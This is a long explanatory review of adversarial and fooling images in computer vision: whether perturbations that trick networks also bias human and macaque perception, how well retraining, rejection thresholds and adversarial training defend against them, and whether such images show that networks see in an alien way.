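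They also point out that a perturbation of 32 levels might cover up the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one might not. When they repeated the cat and dog test online with no time limit, people still made more errors with the aligned perturbations, 13.5 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent. Some of the original effect may therefore come from hidden details. The airplane test is less open to this objection, because hiding parts of an airplane does not explain why people's answers moved towards whichever animal the networks had been steered to.

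### Which picture is more cat-like?

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They placed two altered copies of one photograph side by side and asked participants which looked more like a certain class. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) gives the example of a vase of flowers, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The question is "Which image is more cat-like?" Neither copy looks anything like a cat, and participants typically felt that their choice was arbitrary.

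ImageNet has no single label for "dog" but 120 labels for breeds. To steer a picture towards a broad class *c*, the researchers combined the networks' scores *S* for the detailed labels:

$$S_c = \log \sum_{i \in c} e^{S_i} - \log \sum_{j \notin c} e^{S_j}$$

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture belongs to the class. If the probabilities of all the dog breeds add up to 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 and the score is 2.2. The search raised the probability of the target class for six networks together. It averaged over random rotations, shifts and changes of size because online participants use different screens and sit at different distances from them.

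The experiment had three versions, each with almost 400 participants. The third column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for how far the predicted copy's share of people's choices exceeded 50 per cent.

| The two copies | Question | Bias (percentage points) | Possible confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like and the same cat made less cat-like, as judged by networks | Which is more cat-like? | 3–5 | One copy may simply be sharper |
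| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5–7 | The aligned perturbation distorts the picture more |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks of trials: which is more truck-like? | 5–7 | People may interpret such an odd question differently |

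The last version provides the best evidence that the class matters. Someone who always chose the sharper or less distorted copy would match the prediction for one question and contradict it for the other. Those choices would cancel out, so a bias can remain only if people's choices depend on the question.

With a limit of 2 levels, people in this version chose the predicted copy 52 per cent of the time. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. The average over all four limits was 55 to 57 per cent, so the average over the three larger limits must have been roughly 56 to 59 per cent. Even at 2 levels, the bias was statistically reliable in all three versions.

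Further checks tested other explanations for the bias. In almost all conditions, it was spread over the pictures in a bell-shaped distribution, so a few odd pictures do not explain it. More conspicuous perturbations did not have a detectably larger effect. People made relatively few errors when naming individual altered pictures, even at 16 levels, so the perturbations had not made a vase look like a cat.

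How strongly a picture biased people correlated only weakly with how strongly it biased a network that had no part in making the perturbations. The correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 across the three versions. Each picture received only about 24 responses, so chance variation in people's answers would have lowered these correlations. Even so, the network predicts the direction of the bias much better than it predicts which pictures produce it most strongly.

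Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on how closely a network resembles the visual system. CNNs borrow their local filters and layered structure from the visual system, while vision transformers do not. Perturbations from both kinds of network biased people's choices, with 51.5 per cent going in the predicted direction for CNNs and 52.5 per cent for transformers, which is not a clear difference. The researchers conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, whatever the network's design.

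In a direct comparison at 16 levels, people chose the transformer's copy as more cat-like 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people were slightly more likely to pick the copy with the stronger edges. Both copies were perturbed towards the same class, so the researchers could not reverse the question as they had with "cat" and "truck". People may partly have been choosing the perturbation with more visible structure, whatever class they were asked about.

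### Perturbations that change what people report

Small perturbations may be able to affect people by more than a few percentage points. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations designed using an ordinary ResNet-50 with those designed using three other versions of the network. These three had been trained on perturbed pictures, each at a different strength, so that small changes to a picture would not change their labels.

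They limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures to at most 30 in the main comparisons. For a colour picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, the typical change per value is then

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 levels out of 255. Random noise of this size does not disturb people's recognition of objects. By comparison, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130.

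Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab". Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected their answers. When the perturbations came from the version trained to resist changes of length 3, about 90 per cent of answers at the largest of these distances did not match the original object. When the perturbation was designed to produce a particular class, people chose that class 60 per cent of the time. Comparing this with the 11 per cent expected from random guessing understates the effect, because people who recognise the original dog rarely answer "crab". Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same distance, had almost no effect.

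Much smaller changes also had some effect, with people choosing the target more than 10 per cent of the time once the distance passed about 9, a typical change of 6 levels. The same disruption generally took a perturbation about twice as large in people as in a similarly trained network. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect did not depend on a very brief glimpse.

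When the method started from random noise, people still chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although the results for some classes were not convincing pictures. In the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, which used static made by following the gradients of ordinary networks, people chose at chance. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that the choice of network strongly affects whether people can find anything in the result.

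Calling such a picture a crab may not be a mistake. In the experiments with flashed pictures, the original label counted as correct because people with unlimited time generally still gave it. But Gaziv and colleagues tested viewing times only up to 800 milliseconds. If people kept answering "crab" however long they looked, the perturbation would have made the picture resemble a crab, and a network's answer of "crab" would match theirs. The result would still be remarkable because the change was so small.

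*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) contrasts these findings of almost no effect with those of Veerabadran's team, who found that perturbations from ordinary networks influence people. The two results are compatible because a choice between two nearly identical copies can reveal a bias of 2 percentage points, which a task in which people name a single picture would probably miss. Veerabadran's team also found few errors when people named single pictures. Their perturbations had to fool six networks under many changes of position and size, which probably helped them transfer to people.

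### Neurons and category boundaries

A later paper, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), looked for similar effects in the brains of macaques. The researchers recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. On the first day, they measured the responses of typically ten recording sites to ordinary photographs and fitted a network to them. Overnight, they used the network to design changes to new photographs that should raise the activity of one site without affecting the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the altered photographs.

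The altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals, but the activity of the chosen site rose sharply. One site fired between 54 and 294 times per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. Activity at other sites usually changed little. The network tended to overestimate the effects, but it predicted fairly well which combinations of sites would be easiest to influence.

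The network also predicted that no single pattern would work on every photograph, so each photograph needed its own perturbation. By contrast, a single universal perturbation can change a CNN's labels for most images. The experiment measured the monkeys' neurons, not what they recognised, so it doesn't show that a perturbed photograph looked like something else to them.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) extends the comparison between ordinary and attack-resistant networks to models of the human brain. It uses recorded brain scans from areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and reports that perturbations shift the responses of resistant models, but not ordinary ones, in brain-like directions. Most of the analyses used perturbations too small for people to detect in a pilot experiment.

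A network that can influence people's answers may still draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the four attack-resistant networks matched people at about the chance rate on pictures designed to divide them. Even when all ten viewers of a picture agreed, each network matched them only 45 to 55 per cent of the time. The rate was similar when people said they were certain.

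Training against small perturbations controls a network's labels only near ordinary photographs, and these pictures came from an image generator that could produce images much farther away. The four networks were also trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel, while the most effective networks in the 2023 study were trained with a limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with a per-pixel limit were significantly worse at shifting people's answers, so the chance-level result may not apply to the networks that influenced people most.

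### Eyes, screens and classification

People and ordinary networks respond very differently to the same perturbations. In the "cat" and "truck" experiment with a limit of 2 levels, a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose the predicted copy 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people, where chance is 50 per cent. Standard attacks with a limit of about 8 levels left two ordinary face classifiers with no correct labels, while people still named most objects correctly with a limit of 16. Inattention explains a little of the difference, because people who don't look properly choose at random.

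Zhou and Firestone suggest that part of the difference between people and networks arises before classification begins. A network receives exact numbers, but a person sees a picture through a screen and eyes, which have limited resolution and sensitivity to contrast. Perturbations like the panda's are often too small for a monitor to display, in which case the person and the network are classifying different pictures. If people could see the perturbation, they might respond to it just as the network does, so the panda would be weak evidence about how people recognise objects.

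They add that such perturbations rarely still work after even a slight rotation or change of size. For both reasons, they consider visible adversarial images a better test of whether people and networks classify objects alike.

Dujmović and colleagues doubt that acuity is the main explanation, for two reasons. First, the same evolutionary algorithm produced some fooling images that people could match to the network's label and others that they could not. It would be odd if the network relied on invisible details only in the second group. Second, networks also fail when a picture's colours change or an object is turned to an unusual angle, even though people easily see these changes and still recognise the object.

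These replies show that networks respond differently from people even to things that people can see. But they do not rebut the narrower claim about the panda, and the acuity argument still holds for changes smaller than one level. The evolved images contain visible shapes, and a network's trouble with an unusual pose does not show how a person would respond to a perturbation that no screen can display.

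The experiments with larger perturbations are a better test of how far the argument extends. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* used perturbations that were large enough to notice and were built only from details that survived a retinal layer, a model of the eye's blur. People made only a few percentage points more errors on these images. If acuity were the main obstacle to fooling people, the perturbations should have fooled them about as often as they fooled the test networks. However, the retinal layer imitated only the loss of sharpness away from the centre of vision, not the eye's sensitivity to contrast or colour.

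Zhou and Firestone noted that the flashed pictures had been adapted to human eyes, whereas the images in their own experiments had been made without regard for human vision. The adaptation may not have mattered much, because when Veerabadran and colleagues later added a similar blurring layer, they could not detect a reliably strong increase in people's bias.

The difference between ordinary and attack-resistant networks is also hard to explain by acuity alone. At the same distance from the original picture, the ordinary network's perturbations left people's answers almost unchanged, while the attack-resistant network's changed about 90 per cent of them. Perturbations at the same distance can differ in visibility, since the eye may blur away a fine pattern more easily than a broad one. But a screen can show a typical change of 20 levels, and people who saw the ordinary network's perturbations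 still named the original object.

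## Can training stop either kind of image from working?

The obvious remedy for either kind of image is to add it to the training data with the correct label. A perturbed panda can be labelled "panda", but static that a network classifies as "robin" fits none of the existing labels, so researchers have to add a new one. Training on one kind of image also tests whether both kinds have the same cause. If they do, the training should give some protection against the other kind.

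### An extra class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class, for fooling images, to MNIST. They evolved indirectly encoded images against LeNet, put 6,000 of them in the new class, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. Then they evolved images against the new network, added 1,000 of those to the same class, and trained again. Half of the added images came from the start of each search and half from the end.

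Each new network learned to put the earlier images in the fooling class, but the next search found new images that fooled it. The networks' median confidence in the new images fell to 72.5 per cent for the fourth network and 76.1 per cent for the seventh, but recovered both times. It was 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth and last network, although fooling images by then made up about a quarter of the training set.

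Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. The researchers put 9,000 fooling images in a new class, making it about seven times the size of an ordinary class. The network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6 per cent. Without the oversized class, retraining did not prevent fooling.

To find out what the retrained network had learned, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from the Picbreeder website, made with the same kind of formula as the fooling images. It put 45 of them (64 per cent) in the fooling class, so it had learned the style of these images, whether or not they show an object. Images from the start of each search may have contributed to this, because they had the style before the search made them good at fooling a network. The researchers suspect that the style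 is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why only the ImageNet network improved.

The researchers retrained the ImageNet network only once and attacked it again only with indirect encoding. The fall to 11.7 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well retraining works against static, or of what a second round would have produced.

Gupta and colleagues retrained three networks with an extra class, using 12,000 fooling images for each. The table shows the networks' median confidence on new fooling images, in per cent, before and after retraining.

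| Network | Indirect encoding | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 → 83.97 | 99.91 → 99.72 | 96.85 → 97.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 98.02 → 99.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 → 75.42 | 99.49 → 99.95 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

The figures for SPOOF, which changes one pixel value at a time, can't be compared fairly before and after retraining, because the search had 50,000 steps per class before and 150,000 after. The two evolutionary methods were allowed the same amount of search both times. Retraining greatly weakened only one of the nine attacks, direct encoding on ResNet-50, which still fooled the network for 35.4 per cent of the classes.

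AlexNet's small drop under indirect encoding looks inconsistent with the large drop in the earlier experiment, most likely because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, while Nguyen and colleagues trained the network on the enlarged dataset for about ten days. With the earlier layers frozen, AlexNet had to separate fooling images from photographs using features it had learned for photographs alone. The newer results are therefore strong evidence against retraining only the last layer as a fix, but weaker evidence against retraining the whole network.

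### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An extra class needs examples of what to reject. A more general defence would reject anything unlike the training data, including kinds of image that nobody has made yet. Suppose a function *g*(*x*) measures how familiar an input is, and the classifier refuses to answer when *g*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*. An attacker who wants the label *t* then has to solve

$$\max_x \; p_t(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \geq \tau$$

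where *p*ₜ is the network's confidence in *t*. A strange image that turns up by accident will probably fail the familiarity test. An attacker can search for one that passes, just as the original search looked for one with high confidence. Raising the threshold makes the search harder, but it also rejects more genuine pictures that happen to be unusual.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to give no confident label to random noise. Its error rate on such noise fell to zero, and it got no worse at classifying real digits. But deliberately altering the noise with a single gradient step was enough to fool it again. The repeated MNIST retraining had much the same result. Each network rejected the old images but accepted new ones that a search had adapted to it.

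Some later evidence favours the generative models that Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to use against improbable images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers with a generative component predicted people's labels for artificial images better than purely discriminative ones did. But this tests which label a network chooses, and a network could choose the same labels as people and still accept an image optimised to look probable.

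### Training on the worst perturbation

Random examples are just as ineffective for teaching a network to resist perturbations. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, the fast gradient sign method still caused errors on 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4 per cent without any defence. Random changes mostly cancel out, so few of the training examples were difficult.

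Adversarial training uses the most damaging change instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the change *δ*, of at most *ε* per pixel, that most increases the loss *L* for the correct label *y*. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make that worst loss small on average. In practice, the program alternates between the two. It alters a batch of training pictures, updates the network on them with their original labels, and then uses the updated network to alter the next batch.

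For a classifier that adds up weighted pixels, like the earlier one for cats and dogs, the worst change lowers the correct label's score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that give a large margin relative to that sum.

Adversarial training resembles weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but its penalty fades once the model classifies a picture correctly by a comfortable margin, whereas weight decay continues regardless. The difference mattered on MNIST, where a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 in the first layer left a maxout network with more than 5 per cent errors on its own training data, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results.

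Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks by giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and the loss on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. A large maxout network also made fewer errors on ordinary digits. Its error rate was 1.14 per cent without adversarial training and averaged 0.78 per cent with it. But the remaining errors on altered digits were not much less confident than before, with an average confidence of 81.4 per cent.

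The 17.9 per cent figure comes from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that such a test can be very misleading. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, networks trained with the one-step method labelled 84.89 per cent of untouched pictures correctly, but none under AutoAttack. The method worked better at a limit of 4/255, where the networks labelled 61.58 per cent correctly under AutoAttack.

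In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made training with projected gradient descent the standard approach, but its many steps take a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps per picture and estimate that each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### How much accuracy survives

RobustBench is a public ranking of attack-resistant networks. It measures robust accuracy as the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* compares the ranked networks, the newest of which dates from 2024, with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset, with accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

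| Dataset | Limit per colour value | Untouched pictures | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, untouched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.0 |

All three leading networks combine adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack still succeeds on about one in five of the pictures that the leading network otherwise labels correctly. The ImageNet test is easier in one respect, because its limit is half as large.

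The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the best ordinary networks often have different designs from the robust ones. *VanillaBench* compared robust networks with published results for ordinary networks of exactly the same design, and found an average drop in accuracy on untouched pictures of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) tested this more directly by training three sizes of one transformer design on ImageNet, both ordinarily and for robustness, and found a drop of about 10 per cent. The small gain that Goodfellow and colleagues saw on MNIST has therefore not carried over to photographs.

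More computing power would raise robust accuracy only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, and the best classified 74 per cent of pictures correctly under AutoAttack. From the trend, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, which is roughly how well people did on the attacked pictures in a small study. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

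### Does one defence help with the other kind?

None of the retraining experiments with evolved fooling images included an adversarially trained network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes the closest test, an experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020). They took pairs of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and adjusted an image's pixels until the two networks classified it in sharply different ways. When one network was ordinary and the other adversarially trained, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When both had adversarial training, the images were often unrecognisable, much like fooling images.

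So adversarial training does not stop a network from giving a confident label to a meaningless image. The experiment may exaggerate how easily this happens, because its search required two networks to disagree, which ruled out any picture of an object that both recognise. A search against a single network could produce such a picture.

People usually picked the target class for images that Gaziv and colleagues made from noise with an adversarially trained network, but they could only guess when shown static made with ordinary networks. Adversarial training therefore seems to change what a search for high confidence finds, at least for some classes.

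The likely reason is that the training penalises a network for relying on patterns that a small change can reverse. To raise the confidence of such a network, a search has to add larger patterns, which people can see. Goodfellow and colleagues saw an early sign of this when the learned filters in their maxout network became more localised and easier to interpret. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites several later studies, including one by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in which images optimised with adversarially trained networks also influenced people. Many such images come from following a network's gradient, so the gradient must point towards something people can recognise.

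This protection is limited to images near ordinary photographs. The generated images in the same paper lie outside that range, and across 17 adversarially trained networks tested on them, there was no reliable link between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

There is less evidence on whether training against fooling images helps a network resist perturbed ones. Nguyen's and Gupta's teams did not report testing their retrained networks on perturbed photographs. The maxout network that learned to reject random noise became no better at classifying ordinary digits, whereas adversarial training reduced errors on them. This suggests the two kinds of training teach a network different things, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not report how the noise-rejecting network handled perturbed digits.

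Researchers have tried one other defence, averaging several networks, against both kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues still evolved fooling images for many classes when they averaged three networks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks, and the group misclassified 91.1 per cent of digits when the perturbations were designed for the whole group and 87.9 per cent when they were designed for just one member. Averaging fails against both kinds of image, so these results don't show whether the two have the same cause.

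On the available evidence, the two kinds of image exploit overlapping but different weaknesses. Reliance on fragile patterns makes networks vulnerable to perturbations and probably helps static fool ordinary networks, so adversarial training affects both. High confidence in unfamiliar images is a separate weakness that adversarial training does not target.

### Changes that a network should notice

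Adversarial training rewards a network for ignoring every change within the limit, even though some of those changes may alter what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) raised this criticism, describing a trade-off in which a network that becomes less sensitive to irrelevant changes may also miss relevant ones.

If two pictures from different classes differ by no more than 2*ε* at any pixel, the image halfway between them is within *ε* of both, so the training requires two different labels for it. Goodfellow's closest pair of different MNIST digits was 0.76 apart, so this conflict would begin at an *ε* of 0.38, and the common limit of 0.3 avoids it.

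But the dataset doesn't contain every possible digit. Suppose someone closes the open top of a 4 with a grey stroke of brightness 0.3. Some people might now read it as a 9, but the model is still trained to label it "4" because the change is within the limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that this happens with photographs. They asked people to label CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered, within a limit of 8/255, to fool their best network. From the answers, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 per cent of attacked pictures. One altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. The study was small, so the exact share is uncertain.

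Such pictures distort the measurement of robustness as well as the training. When an attack changes a picture of a horse so much that people would label it differently, the test counts a network as fooled if it changes its label too, and as correct if it still answers "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues therefore want attacks to produce only pictures that still fit their original label. The limit on the size of the change would then have to vary by picture, since a change that doesn't affect what people see in a sharp photograph may do so in a blurred one.

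Fooling images show a more extreme form of the same insensitivity. In Borji's experiments, a photograph gradually turned into coloured noise, yet the network kept the original label with almost full confidence. Training against perturbations teaches a network to keep its label when the picture changes, but to resist fooling images it must also learn to drop the label when the object is gone. A network could in principle do both, but it would have to learn which changes destroy the object, and it can't learn that from a fixed limit on changes to pixel values.

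## Do these images show that networks see in an alien way?

Many researchers have inferred from fooling images and perturbed ones that networks do not see a poorer version of what people see, but something else altogether. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks confidently give these images labels that people would not give them.
2. A system that recognised objects in the way people do would not give them those labels either.
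3. Networks therefore process images in a fundamentally different way from people.

Odd mistakes alone don't show that networks see in an alien way. A short-sighted person misreads signs that others can read, but nobody calls short-sighted vision alien, because blurred input explains the difference. Anyone arguing that networks see in an alien way has to rule out explanations of that sort and show that networks rely on different features from those people use, or combine the same features differently.

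### One argument for each kind of image

If static is enough for a network to give the label "robin", the network doesn't need a beak, a wing or the outline of a bird. Perturbed images test whether it can also ignore such features when they are present. The altered panda still has the ears, fur and outline that people recognize it by, but a faint pattern outweighs them in the network.

Neither failure implies the other, so evidence about one kind of image doesn't settle the argument for the other.

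| | Fooling image | Perturbed adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| What the network does | Gives a confident label where people see no object | Drops the right label after a change people hardly notice |
| What the argument infers | Features that would not satisfy a person are enough for the network | Details that people disregard can outweigh the object |
| What would undermine the inference | People see the same resemblance when they have the same choice of labels | People would respond to the change if their eyes and screens passed it on |

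The label-guessing experiments weaken the claim that people would not give fooling images the same labels as networks do, but only for some of the evolved images and not for static made by following the gradient. Perturbed images shift people's choices towards the network's label, but usually by only a few percentage points. This leaves a very large difference between people and networks, and the dispute is about its cause.

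### Sham villages and poor models

Goodfellow and colleagues took both kinds of error as a sign that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind their labels. They compared a trained classifier to a "Potemkin village", a row of sham house fronts that looks convincing from the road, because it works on naturally occurring pictures but fails on unlikely ones.

This comparison differs from the alien argument, under which the village would have real houses of an unfamiliar kind rather than fronts with nothing behind them. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on perturbed pictures with seemingly wrong labels, and it could still classify many normal photographs. At least some of the hidden patterns therefore carry real information, which is evidence against the sham village comparison. The result is compatible with the alien conclusion, however, and may even support it.

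*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) makes the most sweeping case that networks differ from people. It treats adversarial images as one of more than a dozen discrepancies, and its examples are fooling images. Other researchers had suggested that such images are just illusions that affect networks. Bowers and colleagues reply that these illusions are nothing like human ones. A system can have illusions and still be a good visual system. But the reply is right if the question is whether networks resemble people, because a good model of human vision should have roughly the illusions that humans have.

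They also point out that people don't need training on fooling images to avoid calling them familiar objects. The comparison is a little unfair, because people see plenty of meaningless texture in ordinary life and can say that it shows nothing, while every picture in a network's usual training set is labeled as an object.

Much of their paper concerns the evidence that networks are good models of vision. Researchers who hold this view often cite how well networks predict brain activity, and if networks worked like brains, a few strange errors might not matter much. A common measure is representational similarity analysis. Researchers show the same pictures to a brain and a network, and measure how far apart each system's responses are for every pair of pictures. They then correlate the two sets of distances. The score is high if, for example, both systems respond similarly to a cat and a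 dog but very differently to a car.

Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dujmović and others trained a network on photographs containing small patches of pixels that indicated the class, and the network learned to use them. When the patches were in certain positions, the network was as similar to recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex as networks trained on ordinary photographs were. A network can therefore score highly on this measure while recognising objects in a way that no monkey does. Bowers and colleagues compare this to a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works by a different mechanism.

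The rankings can also change from one dataset to another. Brain-Score, a public benchmark for how closely networks match primate brains and behaviour, included two datasets for the first visual area of the cortex. One network ranked in the top ten on one dataset, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the other, with a score of 0.245. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.42.

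These findings remove a reason to doubt the alien argument's conclusion, though they don't directly support either of its premises. They mean that a network's good predictions of brain activity don't show that it processes images as the brain does. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run controlled experiments instead, changing one property of a picture at a time to see which ones matter.

The journal published their paper with commentaries, some of which accept the failures but don't share the pessimism. In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) agree that networks often fail to capture known constraints on human perception. They would keep deep learning but train networks on tasks that require understanding scenes or preparing skilled actions, as biological vision evolved to do. A network may differ from people because it was trained only to name objects.

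*Where do the hypotheses come from?* (Anderson, Storrs and Fleming, 2023) gives an example. People misjudge how glossy a surface is when its shape or lighting changes. A network trained to report the true gloss didn't predict these mistakes, but networks that learned to summarise and predict images, with no information about gloss, made the same pattern of correct and incorrect judgements as people. Changing the training goal made the networks' errors match human ones. If the same were true of object recognition, fooling images would show that training to name objects produces an unfamiliar way of seeing, but they wouldn't show that networks must see that way.

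### When similar abilities give different answers

Even a large difference in behaviour can have a superficial cause. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). For example, a fluent speaker may know the grammar of a long sentence but still lose track of it because of limited memory.

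Psychologists rely on this distinction when they compare minds. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers measured where babies looked, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. In another case, a fairer test confirmed that the minds differed. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

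Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Experiments on adversarial images have already used the first two. Elsayed and colleagues limited their networks by putting a model of the eye in front of them, and Zhou and Firestone limited people by making them choose from a list of labels.

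His example of the third comes from work on tiny patches of photographs. People can recognise an airplane from a patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same patches fell only gradually, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people depend on discrete features in a way that networks don't. But they had chosen the patches to suit people, and when Funke and colleagues chose patches to suit a network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply.

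Firestone regards the remaining difference, that people and networks need different patches, as less significant than the pattern they share. But the difference matters more for the argument that networks see in an alien way. That argument is that networks rely on features that people don't, and the need for different patches is evidence for this.

His distinction weakens the premise that a system with human-like recognition would never give these labels. Such a system might give them if it had no option to answer "nothing", or if it received details that human eyes lose. But these conditions explain only part of the difference between people and networks. People choosing from a list of labels hardly agreed with the network when every option suited the picture, and perturbations adapted to a model of the eye still affected people far less than networks.

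Firestone himself describes one difference that remains when people and networks are tested fairly, which is the ability to judge whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine CNNs on simple line drawings. The networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were identical. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The limits of human eyesight can't explain this difference, because people did better, and both people and networks chose between the same two answers. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can solve similar problems.

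Later networks did better on test images that closely resembled their training images. Bowers and colleagues report that when Puebla and Bowers drew the shapes in a new style, networks often failed again, which suggests that they had learned something about the drawings rather than the general relation. This is good evidence that networks process images differently from people, but the task involved no adversarial images, and a network could be unable to judge sameness and still recognise robins as people do.

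A weakness of Firestone's approach is that a defender of networks can always suggest another constraint that nobody has removed. Firestone accepts that no test is final, and argues only that each fair test leaves less room for superficial explanations. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, think the difficulty lies partly in the study of people. Researchers often haven't decided which human abilities a model must reproduce, so they can't say which failures would count against it.

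People also tend to measure other systems against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". The untested description of fooling images as "totally unrecognizable" was an example. A claim about what people would do needs an experiment, even when the answer seems obvious, because it is a claim about behaviour.

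### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that the patterns in adversarial images that people can't see may be artefacts, which are regular, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Discussions of these images often assume that such patterns are either real properties of objects or meaningless noise. Lens flare in a photograph is an artefact, and so is the Doppler effect, the change in pitch of a train's horn as it passes. Someone who doesn't know about the Doppler effect may conclude that the horn itself has changed its note, but people who understand it can use it to measure speed, as weather radar does.

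His closest comparison with a network is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when someone builds a sudden jump out of smooth waves. Take a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, stays there for half a cycle, and jumps back. Adding up the first *n* waves of its Fourier series gives

$$f_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

With five waves, the curve rises to about 1.18 after the jump before settling near 1. The peak comes 18 degrees after the jump, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18 high but comes only 0.7 degrees after the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it.

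The overshoot is useful for locating the jump, but it is also misleading because the signal never rises above 1. Buckner thinks it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that the later layers of a deep network contain similar patterns. The fragile pattern in the altered panda might really tend to appear when a network transforms photographs of gibbons. The mistake would then be to interpret the pattern as a gibbon, just as it is a mistake to hear the Doppler effect as a change in the horn.

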